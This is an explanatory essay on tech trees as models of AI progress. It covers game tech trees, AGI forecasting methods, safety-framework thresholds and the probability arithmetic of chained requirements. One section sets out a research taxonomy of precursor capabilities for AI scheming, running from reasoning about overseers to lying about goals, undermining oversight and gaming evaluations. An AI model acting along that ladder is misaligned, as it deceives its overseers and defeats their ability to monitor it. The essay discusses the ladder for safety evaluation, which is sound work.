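# Tech trees and innovation research as models of AI progress

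## What is a tech tree, and what does it claim about technology?

A technology tree, or tech tree, is a chart of technologies in which each one becomes available only after certain earlier ones. Tech trees come from strategy games. In the 1991 computer game *Civilization*, a player who wants railways must first research the steam engine and bridge building, and can start laying track as soon as the research on railways is complete. People now use the same vocabulary for real technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). A *prerequisite* is something required to build a given technology or capability. An *unlock* is a discrete event after which a previously unavailable technology or capability becomes available.

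### Where the chart came from

The British designer Francis Tresham published the board game *Civilization* in 1980. Players bought advances such as philosophy and democracy as cards, and many cards made later ones cheaper. In 1991, Sid Meier and Bruce Shelley made a computer game of the same name, with an "Advances Chart" that players came to call the tech tree. *The Game of Everything*, a 2018 series of articles on the computer game's history, describes Tresham's set of advances as close to Meier's chart. Meier says he had played the board game only once and did not have it in mind.

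Accounts differ on how much historical research went into the 1991 chart. *The Game of Everything*, which draws on interviews with both designers, describes them spending hours with history books and arguing at length about what led to what. In Asterisk (2025), Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer who also works on AI evaluation, repeats a story that Meier threw the chart together after cursory research, meaning to make the "real" one later, and then kept it because it was fun. Either way, the designers drew some links for gameplay. Other links reflect a motive more than a technical need. For example, labor unions require mass production in the game because bad factory conditions gave workers a reason to organise.

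Mathematically, the chart is a *directed acyclic graph*. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. "Directed" means each link is an arrow, here from an earlier technology to a later one. "Acyclic" means following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The word "tree" is slightly inaccurate, since a node in a true tree has only one parent and most nodes in Meier's chart have two.

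Five nodes are enough to show how it works. The fan site CivFanatics lists these prerequisites for the 1991 game:

- Alphabet needs nothing.
- Writing needs Alphabet.
- Code of Laws needs Alphabet.
- Literacy needs Writing and Code of Laws.
- The Republic needs Code of Laws and Literacy.

If K is the set of technologies a player already has and P(x) is the set of prerequisites for technology x, the player can research x exactly when P(x) ⊆ K, meaning that everything in P(x) is also in K. This is an *AND-dependency*, because x requires every item in P(x). The 1991 chart has no *OR-dependencies*, where any one of several alternatives is enough. The distinction between the two matters a great deal once a forecaster attaches probabilities to the arrows.

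The five nodes allow exactly two orders of discovery. Alphabet comes first, then Writing and Code of Laws in either order, then Literacy, then The Republic. The arrow from Code of Laws to The Republic is redundant, because Literacy already requires Code of Laws. Longer chains can create odd requirements. In the same chart, a civilization must discover Ceremonial Burial before Computers, because a chain of prerequisites connects them through Mysticism, Astronomy, Navigation, Magnetism, Electricity and Electronics.

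### Four claims in one picture

None of this is a problem in a game. But someone who uses the chart as a model of real technology makes four separate claims, which are easy to accept or reject all together.

The hardest claim to deny is *necessity*, the claim that some technologies strictly require others. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* gives the examples of the aeroplane, which was impossible before the internal combustion engine, and the skyscraper, which was impossible before cheap steel girders. One can quibble that an aeroplane only needs enough power for its weight, but the combustion engine supplied that power, and a waterwheel could not have.

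A tech tree also implies *discreteness*, the claim that progress comes in separate steps. In the game, research fills up a box, and the player gets no benefit until the box is full. A player who has done half the research for Pottery can't use any of it. Applied to the world, this means that people go from lacking a technology to having it at a single moment.

*Fixed order* is the claim that, throughout history, the same technologies would arrive in about the same sequence no matter who did the research. The AI startup Mechanize has defended a version of this view. Necessity alone does not imply a fixed order. Seven advances in the 1991 chart have no prerequisites, so a player could discover those seven alone in 5,040 different orders without breaking a rule. Anyone arguing for a fixed order must also explain why inventors with a choice keep making the same one.

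The last claim is *immediate availability*. When a player finishes Pottery, every city in the civilization can start building a granary. Construction takes time, so even the game has some delay between knowing how to make something and having it. But nobody has to hear about pottery, pay for lessons or change old habits. In *Playing Games with Technology*, Will Slocombe of the University of Liverpool notes that throughout the series, a discovery applies to the entire civilization at once and unequal access to technology hardly appears.

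Each claim can be true where another is false. Early light bulbs burned out too quickly to be practical, according to Roots of Progress. Electric lighting strictly required a bulb that lasted, but engineers can extend a bulb's lifetime a few hours at a time, so the necessity claim is true here and the discreteness claim is false. A field could also move entirely by sudden jumps that might have come in any order, in which case only the discreteness claim would be true.

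The hourglass shows how little prerequisites can determine the order in which technologies appear. Water clocks, which work on a similar principle, are at least 3,500 years old, and glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old. Yet Fortier-Dubois reports that the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans began building mechanical clocks. The prerequisites did not require the mechanical clock, the harder device to build, to come first. Conversely, if every firm tries the cheapest route first, the order may be quite stable even though a more expensive route was always open. All of these claims could also be true even if a finished technology took fifty years to reach most of the people who could use it.

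Evidence against one of these claims may not count against another. For example, evidence that factories were slow to adopt electric motors would count against immediate availability but not against necessity. Forecasts also depend on different claims. Predicting when a laboratory will first build a system that can do a certain job may require assuming only necessity and estimating how long the missing pieces will take, but predicting how that system will affect employment the year after requires assuming something close to immediate availability.

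Slocombe lists six assumptions behind the games' trees, a few of which fall outside these four. One is that every technology has a use, so research never reaches a dead end. Others are that no technology exists outside the chart and that the chart never changes during play. *The Game of Everything* adds that a civilization can never lose an advance, which is hard to reconcile with what western Europe forgot after the fall of Rome. Few people who apply tech trees to AI would defend these assumptions, but it is easy to assume there are no dead ends when planning a research programme.

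Slocombe's best evidence is that the designers changed the prerequisites for Computers from game to game. They were Mathematics and Electronics in 1991, and Mass Production and Miniaturization in the 1996 sequel. The 2001 game instead made Computers a prerequisite for Miniaturization, and by 2016 a player needed Electricity and Radio to get Computers. These charts cannot all describe strict requirements. Slocombe reads the changes as a record of what people used computers for when each game came out, with calculation giving way to media and networks. The designers did not settle on what computers required even though computers already existed, and a forecaster is in a worse position when drawing arrows to a technology that nobody has built.

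### Influence and necessity

Fortier-Dubois has tried to draw the chart for real history in his *historical tech tree*, an online database that runs from stone tools to robotaxis. It held over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links when he described it in Asterisk. It had grown to 2,250 technologies and 3,000 links by the time of the New Books Network interview *The Universal Tech Tree*, about a year after the May 2025 release.

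He accepts the usual complaint that game trees make history look linear and predetermined, but blames most of that on the needs of game design. He argues that technologies really do form a directed acyclic graph, because inventions always descend from something earlier. This is true, but any graph whose arrows all run from earlier dates to later ones has no loops, whatever the arrows mean. A chart of which composers influenced later ones would have none either. The dates also hide loops that exist in practice. Engineers use computers to design the chips for better computers, and the chart shows no loop only because each generation gets its own node.

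The meaning of a tech tree depends on what its arrows stand for. Fortier-Dubois recorded a link wherever he found a source describing an invention as an improvement, evolution, application or consequence of an earlier one. The project's description of itself, which the blog (Roughly) Daily reprinted in June 2025, lists "prerequisites, improvements, inspirations" among the connections, whereas the links in *Civilization* are only prerequisites.

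Fortier-Dubois's favourite example shows the gap. Samuel Colt's revolver became popular in the United States in the mid-19th century. In 1874 the French astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed its revolving mechanism for a "photographic revolver", which took a quick series of pictures of Venus crossing the sun. Janssen's device inspired the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey to build a "photographic gun" for studying movement. Marey met Thomas Edison in Paris in 1889, and two years later Edison and William Kennedy Dickson produced the kinetograph, generally considered the first movie camera. Nobody knows what Marey and Edison discussed, and Fortier-Dubois says only that Marey likely influenced Edison.

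Even if every link in this story is sound, a world without revolvers might still have had films. In 1878, Eadweard Muybridge photographed a galloping horse in rapid sequence with a row of separate cameras. A movie camera needs some way to take many pictures in quick succession, and a revolving mechanism was one of several. The revolver influenced the movie camera, but the camera's dependency on particular devices was an OR-dependency, meaning that a different mechanism could have filled the same role.

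Other links in the database come much closer to necessity. Weather forecasting had to wait for the telegraph, because earlier messages travelled too slowly compared with the air masses they described. Even here, the strict requirement is for messages that travel faster than the weather, and radio would have met it had radio come first. To tell the two kinds of link apart, we can imagine that the earlier technology never existed and ask whether the later one would be impossible, or just delayed, more expensive or different in form. The database isn't enough to settle this by itself, however many nodes it has, because it records only the one history that happened.

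The database's rules also limit what the tree can show. Roughly, an invention gets a node if it has its own Wikipedia page and gives people a new capability instead of adjusting an existing design. The tree therefore includes the Benz car of 1885 but not the ordinary new models that followed it. This leaves out incremental improvement, which may be most of what engineers do. The tree also has little on how technologies spread, such as how the compass got from China to the Middle East and Europe. When several people made the same invention independently, the tree usually shows only the first, with exceptions such as writing, so nobody can use it to count how often independent invention happens.

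Technologies are also hard to date. Fortier-Dubois prefers to use the year of the first practical version, but for light-emitting diodes he finds three defensible years: 1927, when Oleg Losev made a working one; 1962, when two American companies reinvented them; and 1968, when Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays. The choice of year can change the measured gap between a prerequisite and its successor by about four decades.

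A missing arrow also means little. The historical tree began with about 1.1 links per technology, against about 1.7 in Meier's chart, though real inventions presumably depend on at least as many others as imaginary ones do. Fortier-Dubois says that many links still need adding. He told New Books Network that the format makes inventions more discrete than would be ideal, and he does not think anyone can extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology. The tree is good evidence that inventions depend on earlier ones, often surprising ones. It provides almost no evidence about discreteness or immediate availability, because its rules assume discreteness and leave out availability.

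### Terms from innovation research and from AI

Economists and historians who study innovation describe the same events in other ways. *Recombination* means making a new technology by combining existing components or ideas. For example, the makers of punch cards for silk looms combined paper with the mechanism of musical organs. Where recombination dominates, inventors have a growing stock of parts and many possible next steps. *Parallel invention* occurs when two or more people or teams independently invent the same thing at about the same time. It is the natural evidence for fixed order, though it could also mean only that several people had the same parts available. *Path dependence* means that early events or choices have a lasting influence on which technologies people later develop, and it counts against fixed order.

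Two delays affect the timing. The *invention lag* is the time from when a technology becomes technically possible to when someone builds it. For the hourglass, it may have exceeded a thousand years. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology among its users, and the *diffusion lag* is the time from its invention to its wide use.

*Training* is the process in which a computer adjusts an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its data. *Training compute* is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and *effective compute* adjusts that total for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with half the arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old one. Both quantities can rise smoothly, so a forecaster can extend their curves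 without dividing progress into the nodes of a tech tree.

Rules for AI draw on both kinds of picture. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. A *capability threshold* is a specified ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it, so it is much closer to a node on a tech tree.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast and how smooth it would be, and part of that disagreement is about *weak links*, tasks that limit total output no matter how much other tasks improve. If AI designed new drugs instantly but clinical trials still took years, the trials would be the weak link, because patients would still wait years for new drugs.

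## Do AI forecasters and policymakers reason from prerequisites?

A forecaster can rely on a tech tree without drawing one, so it helps to decide in advance what counts as evidence of this. Saying that a new chip "unlocks" something isn't enough, since people often mean only that it helps. It is better evidence if the forecaster names a missing item, treats it as indispensable, and would change the forecast if somebody supplied it. If anyone could calculate the forecast from the past values of some number, without a view on what AI still lacks, that suggests the forecaster isn't reasoning from prerequisites.

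The most direct test would be to ask forecasters to draw the prerequisites they have in mind. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, recommend doing this with causal graphs, in which experts write down milestones and connect them with arrows, making their assumptions explicit. They also argue that researchers already think this way, because choosing one project over another implies a judgement about which milestones lead to which others. This is plausible, but Cremer and Whittlestone didn't measure it. Without such graphs, we have to infer how people reason from published forecasts, expert surveys and policy documents. People write those for an audience, and the reasons a forecaster gives in an interview may not be the ones they used to arrive at a date.

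### Lists of what AI lacks

Prerequisite thinking is easiest to see in lists of what AI still needs to reach a goal. The goal is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In April 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis named three obstacles to AGI: continual learning (learning from experience after training ends), memory, and reasoning that doesn't fail on elementary logic.

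24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports this list alongside Hassabis's changing forecasts. In December 2025 he thought AGI could still be five or ten years away. In May 2026 he said 2030, possibly sooner, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029. A forecaster who worked strictly from a tech tree would move the date when someone solved a problem on the list. But 24matins attributes his growing confidence partly to progress in agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions without waiting for instructions), and he hadn't named agency as an obstacle, so the list alone can't explain the date. Quick progress on agents could reasonably persuade him that the remaining problems will also be solved quickly.

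Researchers often point to continual learning as a major missing component, according to the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), though the audience was a conference on lifelong learning, where one would expect to hear that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case to a wider public in June 2025. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he considered it a major bottleneck that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed some months later, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

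Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also noted that AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. A system that learned on the job as people do would pick up these skills by itself, so Patel couldn't see why anyone who expected such a system soon would be enthusiastic about the environments. The argument works best if continual learning arrives all at once. If models get slightly better at learning on the job each year, teaching them Excel in advance stays worthwhile for some time.

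Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintained that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result. His timeline is shorter because he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research will then produce a great deal of progress in a single year. On this view, continual learning could still be a prerequisite for most jobs without being one for AI research, and the automated researchers might develop it.

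Whether that route is open is a real crux. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a view on which current AI designs can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that would. If so, a human breakthrough is a true prerequisite and Patel's route is closed. (Their report, for the research organisation RAND, has an unusual origin: language models drafted most of it, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.)

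The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models that predict text piece by piece can't reach human-level intelligence, because they lack planning, grounding in the senses, and a *world model*, an internal representation of how the world behaves. He proposes a design that would instead learn abstract representations by observing the world. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. LeCun's list of missing capabilities is closer to a tech tree than Hassabis's, since he rules out reaching human-level AI by making the same models bigger.

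All these lists read as AND-dependencies, with every item required, but they needn't be. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. This is closer to an OR-dependency, where any one item is enough. The pathways may also reinforce one another, so a blocked one might delay superintelligence without preventing it.

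Whether AGI requires new approaches is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, according to Sarma and colleagues. Large expert surveys are poorly suited to studying it because, as Cremer and Whittlestone point out, they don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A respondent might answer 2047 because they think two breakthroughs are still needed, or because they think chips must get cheaper first.

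Cremer had come closer by interviewing 25 experts from computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields about the main limitations that keep current methods from human-level performance. But the question assumes that such limitations exist, so someone who thinks more computing power would be enough has little to add. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which ingredients experts consider missing than of how many experts think any are missing.

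### Turning a list into a map

Cremer and Whittlestone used those interviews to try out their method for finding *canaries*, early warning signs of transformative AI named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* had already summarized an article whose canaries were AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. That article only listed its signs, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone also drew arrows between theirs.

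They start from the premise that "capabilities are achieved sequentially" and that some underlying capabilities unlock progress in many other areas. In their method, experts first name milestones on the way to some event, often by turning each limitation of current AI into a milestone. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks that block everything beyond them.

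For human-level AI, this produced three candidates:

- representations that separate the parts of an input and let a system bind values to variables, which might underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation
- flexible memory, which might unlock continual learning
- the ability to posit things that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention

Hassabis lists memory and continual learning side by side, whereas in this map one leads to the other. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map by themselves to illustrate what the method can produce, and they call it far from definitive. It doesn't show that 25 experts agree on the order.

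The arrows are also weaker than those in *Civilization*. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, though users of the method can tighten this to strict necessity. Cremer and Whittlestone look for bottlenecks, which they define as milestones that block later ones with no alternative pathway around them. This search makes sense only if some of the dependencies are OR-dependencies, because on a chart made only of AND-dependencies, every prerequisite blocks whatever depends on it.

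AI has since made great progress in grammar and mathematics. Either the models acquired suitable representations, or mathematics never strictly required them. We can't tell which from test scores alone, which is a general problem with milestones that concern a system's internal workings. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that the map would need revising and that only trials could establish the method's accuracy. They defend the method by arguing that the realistic alternative is each scholar's private guess. That seems fair, though a published map can also mislead many people at once.

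### Ladders and gates in safety policy

A stricter version comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose a "zoning taxonomy" that breaks each dangerous capability down into *precursory capabilities*. They define these as "but for" skills, without which the more advanced action would be impossible, and borrow the idea from the event trees that engineers use to analyse nuclear accidents. Their worked example is *scheming*, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In condensed form, the ladder runs as follows:

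1. The system can reason about itself and can achieve goals.
2. It can reason that others are able to affect it.
3. It can reason that others have power over it and that its goals differ from theirs.
4. It can reason that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals, and that it needs to undermine their oversight.
5. It can achieve goals covertly, and can lie about its abilities and goals.
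6. It can do these things under strong oversight.
7. It can game evaluations and avoid notice.

This is effectively a tech tree, though Pistillo and Stix offer it only as an illustration and would prefer a network to a single line. Some of the steps depend on earlier ones by definition. For example, a model that can't deceive people at all can't deceive them under strong oversight. Such dependencies are about as certain as any in a tech tree, but they don't guarantee a gap in time between steps, since a single training run might produce a model with three of the capabilities at once.

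Other arrows are weaker than the definition requires. Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who needs locksmithing skills to burgle a vault, and who needs precision and knowledge of locks to acquire those skills. But a thief could bribe a guard instead. They also write that a thief with locksmithing abilities is "more effective" than one without, which is a much weaker claim than saying the burglary requires them. An AI could also reach a dangerous capability by a route that nobody put on the ladder, and a regulator monitoring only the capabilities on it would get no warning.

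Pistillo and Stix propose that companies tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as internal tests find it, before releasing the model. The time between rungs matters because this earlier notice is useful only if the dangerous capability arrives noticeably later. Cremer and Whittlestone also assume a delay after their canaries, but concede that progress after some milestones could be very rapid.

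The AI companies' own safety frameworks look similar but work differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds for dangerous abilities. For example, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one for autonomous AI research and development. Staff test whether a model has the ability or is close to having it, and if the model falls well short, the company can keep its existing safeguards. Under the late 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which Pistillo and Stix describe, staff write a report attesting that the model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

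This gate is a rule for the company's conduct and implies nothing about how the technology develops, just as a speed limit doesn't imply that cars have only two speeds. The words "sufficiently far" suggest a distance along a scale. Pistillo and Stix themselves describe the companies' thresholds as capability levels that need not have causal links between them. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for governments, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, and these are explicitly points on a continuous scale. So a capability threshold is only weak evidence that its author believes in unlocks.

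The frameworks do contain some prerequisite thinking, in their lists of simpler skills that companies test for on the way to a threshold. In 2024 all three companies broke autonomy, a model's ability to sustain itself and act without human help, into such skills. Anthropic listed eight, including deceiving people and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI listed seven, including self-improvement and an understanding of programming. Google DeepMind listed two: acquiring resources and sustaining extra copies of the model. Strict requirements shouldn't vary so much between companies, just as the prerequisites for Computers shouldn't have varied between editions of *Civilization*. The listed skills are probably signs that staff considered worth checking.

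### Forecasts that name no prerequisites

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. They didn't need a theory of what chess programs were missing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most noteworthy success of trend extrapolation in AI, and reports that experts widely consider extrapolation the most common statistical forecasting technique.

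Forecasters now do the same with other numbers. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human professional needs. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

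If H₀ is the task length today, the forecast for t months from now is H₀ × 2^(t/7). Going from one-hour to forty-hour tasks takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 doublings, or about 37 months. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, it would take about 21 months. The calculation doesn't include memory, planning or continual learning.

The forecaster may still accept that AI needs them. Chess programs improved through many separate inventions, and the line on Russell and Norvig's plot included the effects of all of them. Someone who extends a trend may expect researchers to keep finding what they need at about the same rate as before. LeCun would object to such a forecast that the next missing piece is much harder than the previous ones, and that a trend line would not show this until progress had already slowed.

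Chess also had a single rating scale for people and machines, which AGI lacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that there are no metrics for progress towards human-level intelligence as a whole. Anyone extrapolating a trend to AGI therefore has to judge what score or task length would amount to AGI, and their views about missing ingredients can still influence that judgement.

*Compute-centric models* fill the same gap with an estimate of how much computation AGI requires. The forecaster chooses an anchor, typically an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and projects when developers will have enough compute to match it. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, put the median arrival date around 2050. More recent figures for compute and algorithms bring the central estimate to around 2030. Such a model is like a tech tree with one prerequisite,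 except that the prerequisite is a quantity developers can approach gradually. Sarma and colleagues object that Cotra's model assumes, without demonstrating, that brain-equivalent compute leads to AGI. Estimates of the brain's capacity also vary by orders of magnitude.

### Which claims each method assumes

These ways of reasoning differ in how much of the tech tree they need:

| Method | Necessity | Discreteness | Fixed order | Immediate availability |
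|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of missing ingredients | Yes | Often | No | No |
| Artificial canaries | Optional | Partly | Partly | No |
| Zoning taxonomy | Yes | Partly | Yes, on each ladder | No |
| Company capability thresholds | No | In the rule only | No | No |
| Expert surveys and prediction markets | No | In the question only | No | No |
| Compute-centric models | For compute only | No | No | Varies |
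| Trend extrapolation | No | No | No | No |

Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus moved their median date for AGI from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. The platform settles its question using specific criteria, so AGI "arrives" on a particular day even if everyone involved expects gradual improvement. The criteria define what counts as AGI without specifying what must be built first.

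These methods give the least support to the claim of immediate availability. In the 2023 expert survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task. Some respondents presumably expected very slow adoption, although changes in wording alone can move such answers by a decade or more. Sarma and colleagues recommend separate forecasts for when a capability exists, when people deploy it and when society changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

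The complete tech tree, with all four claims, is therefore rare, but people often claim that AI lacks some particular thing it needs. They do so most often when arguing about the limits of current models or designing early warnings, and much less often when calculating dates. There are exceptions. A paper on the odds of transformative AI by 2043 multiplies the probabilities of a chain of required events, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model adds up the time needed to close a list of gaps. Counting methods doesn't show how many forecasters reason from prerequisites, because many people probably use a trend to estimate the date and a list of ingredients to explain it.

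Some forecasts combine continuous trends with discrete milestones. The AI Futures Model runs on continuous quantities but gives its results as dates for named milestones. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, extend METR's trend to the point where agents can carry out week-long projects, and describe this as "potentially unlocking" a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They get the date from a smooth curve but treat the week-long threshold as an unlock. However, an agent that can manage a four-day project would presumably speed up research almost as much as one that can manage a five-day project.

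## How much do assumed prerequisites change a forecast?

A forecaster who has listed what AI still lacks also has to decide how the items depend on one another. That decision can move the forecast date more than any plausible change in their estimated difficulty.

Suppose AI needs solutions to five problems, and each takes three years on average. Suppose the waiting time for each follows an *exponential distribution*, so the chance of a solution next month stays the same however long people have been trying. The chance of solving a given problem within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/3), or about 81% for five years.

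If nobody can start on a problem until the previous one is solved, the averages add up to 15 years. Finishing within five years would take at least five solutions in that time, when the average number is 5/3. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−5/3) × [1 + 5/3 + (5/3)²/2! + (5/3)³/3! + (5/3)⁴/4!], which is about 3%.

If five teams start at once, all five problems are open, so the first solution arrives after 3/5 of a year on average, the next after another 3/4, and so on. The average total is 3 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 6.9 years. The chance that all five teams finish within five years is (1 − e^(−5/3))⁵, or 35%.

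In the final case, each problem has two independent routes, either of which is enough to solve it. The chance that both routes are unfinished after t years is e^(−2t/3), so the average time per problem halves to 1.5 years. The whole project then takes about 3.4 years on average, and the chance of finishing within five years is (1 − e^(−10/3))⁵, or 83%.

| How the problems fit together | Average time | Chance within 5 years |
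|---|---|---|
| One after another | 15 years | 3% |
| One after another, two routes each | 7.5 years | 24% |
| In parallel | 6.9 years | 35% |
| In parallel, two routes each | 3.4 years | 83% |

No single route got easier between the first row and the last. Easier problems alone would cut the forecast from 15 years to 3.4 only if the average time per problem fell from three years to about eight months.

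However, the parallel rows assume extra researchers. If one fixed group splits its effort evenly among the unsolved problems, and progress is proportional to effort, the average goes back to exactly 15 years.

### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known forecast built on a chain of requirements. It was an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and it estimated the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, compared with the judges' range of 10% to 45%.

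Their target is demanding. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of robots and training, and it must already be in use on a large scale. They list ten necessary events and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened:

| Event by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
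| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.40% |

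The arithmetic is right, but as they admit, multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. Their factors have a geometric mean of 58%, which produces a forecast of about 0.4%. If the mean were 79%, the forecast would be about 10%, so moderate pessimism about each of the ten factors lowers the result about twenty-five-fold.

They defend themselves against the charges that they ignored parallel routes and failed to make each estimate properly conditional on the earlier steps.

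The first defence is mostly right. The paper words its steps so generally that "algorithms" covers any design, and it discusses several ways to speed up learning. The exception is the step on robots. Its heading allows for the possibility that transformative AGI won't need robot bodies, but the 60% covers only the chance that good robots exist. The paper tells readers who think robots are unnecessary to enter 100% instead, which raises the final answer only to 0.67%.

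The second defence is weaker, particularly for chips. This step assumes that AI is already cheap to run, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are over 99% sure that this would mean AGI needs far less computation than the human brain. They estimate that running it would take at most 30 million *wafers*, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Yet they give equal probability to seven levels of need, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion. That puts 43% of the probability on 100 million or more, which only their high estimates for training can justify. Dropping the top two levels would raise this step from 46% to 64%. With both corrections, the forecast is 0.9%, so the headline claim still holds.

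A larger problem is that the first three estimates, though reasonable in mid-2023, all look too low now. The case against the algorithms step rested partly on self-driving cars, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. The learning step assumed that AI would otherwise need 20 to 30 years of human-style training for skilled work, and one proposed way around this was practice in simulated tasks. AI companies now buy environments for this kind of practice, though the dispute over continual learning continues.

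The cost step started from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Running an AI that needed this much computation on 2023 chips would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so costs had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. Since nobody knew how much computation AGI would need, the forecasters spread the probability evenly from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation to a hundred thousand times as much as the brain's. Evidence from actual work points to the lower end of that range. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated from METR's tests that AI agents were already about 30 times cheaper than people on a typical software task. That estimate covers only tasks the agents could do, a much narrower range than nearly all human work.

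If we raise the probabilities of the first three steps to, for illustration, 95%, 90% and 60%, the forecast rises from 0.4% to 5%, or to 12% with the corrections for robots and chips.

Faster progress would also raise the probabilities of the last five steps, which together cut the result by more than 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years of that period, so even a short delay could push it past 2043. If it were on course for the early 2030s instead, a war or depression that delayed it by three years wouldn't matter to this forecast.

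### When one route is enough

In *Technology Forecasting*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues against such chains in general. A critic who finds a step that looks unlikely to work is wrong to conclude that the whole technology will fail, because engineers can usually replace the step, approximate it, or redesign the system so that it no longer matters. A technology fails only if every route to it fails. For example, people correctly said that humans would never fly like birds, but humans flew using balloons, propellers and rockets instead.

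Branwen's clearest example of a bad chain treats OR-dependencies as AND-dependencies. It concerns cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. A critic could assign 10% each to dying in a hospital, being preserved within hours, the storage company surviving, and doctors regrowing a healthy body, and conclude that the chance of revival is practically zero. But a person can die somewhere else and still be preserved, and another company can take over the storage.

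The same reasoning explains how a trend can outlast the technology behind it. Vacuum tubes could not shrink past a certain size, but computers kept improving because transistors replaced them. To show that the trend would stop, a forecaster would have had to rule out every possible replacement.

Branwen gives two limits to the argument: a law of physics can block all routes at once, and routes can share a bottleneck. Branwen compares two ways of producing human genomes optimised for chosen traits. Repeated embryo selection depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one workable procedure for that. Synthesising a genome from scratch can use any of several chemical methods, so Branwen bets on synthesis, even though embryo selection had a head start.

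A shared bottleneck greatly delays completion in the five-problem example. In the most favourable case, work runs in parallel and each problem has two routes. If all ten routes have to wait for one new kind of chip that takes three years on average to develop, the average completion time rises from 3.4 years to 6.4, and the chance of finishing within five years falls from 83% to 41%. A forecaster who treated the ten routes as independent would miss this delay.

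Another weakness is that a field can have many routes to a goal and still not reach it any sooner. The Manhattan Project could try several ways of making bomb material because its budget was barely a constraint. Most fields have to choose which routes to fund, and an unfunded route doesn't bring the date forward.

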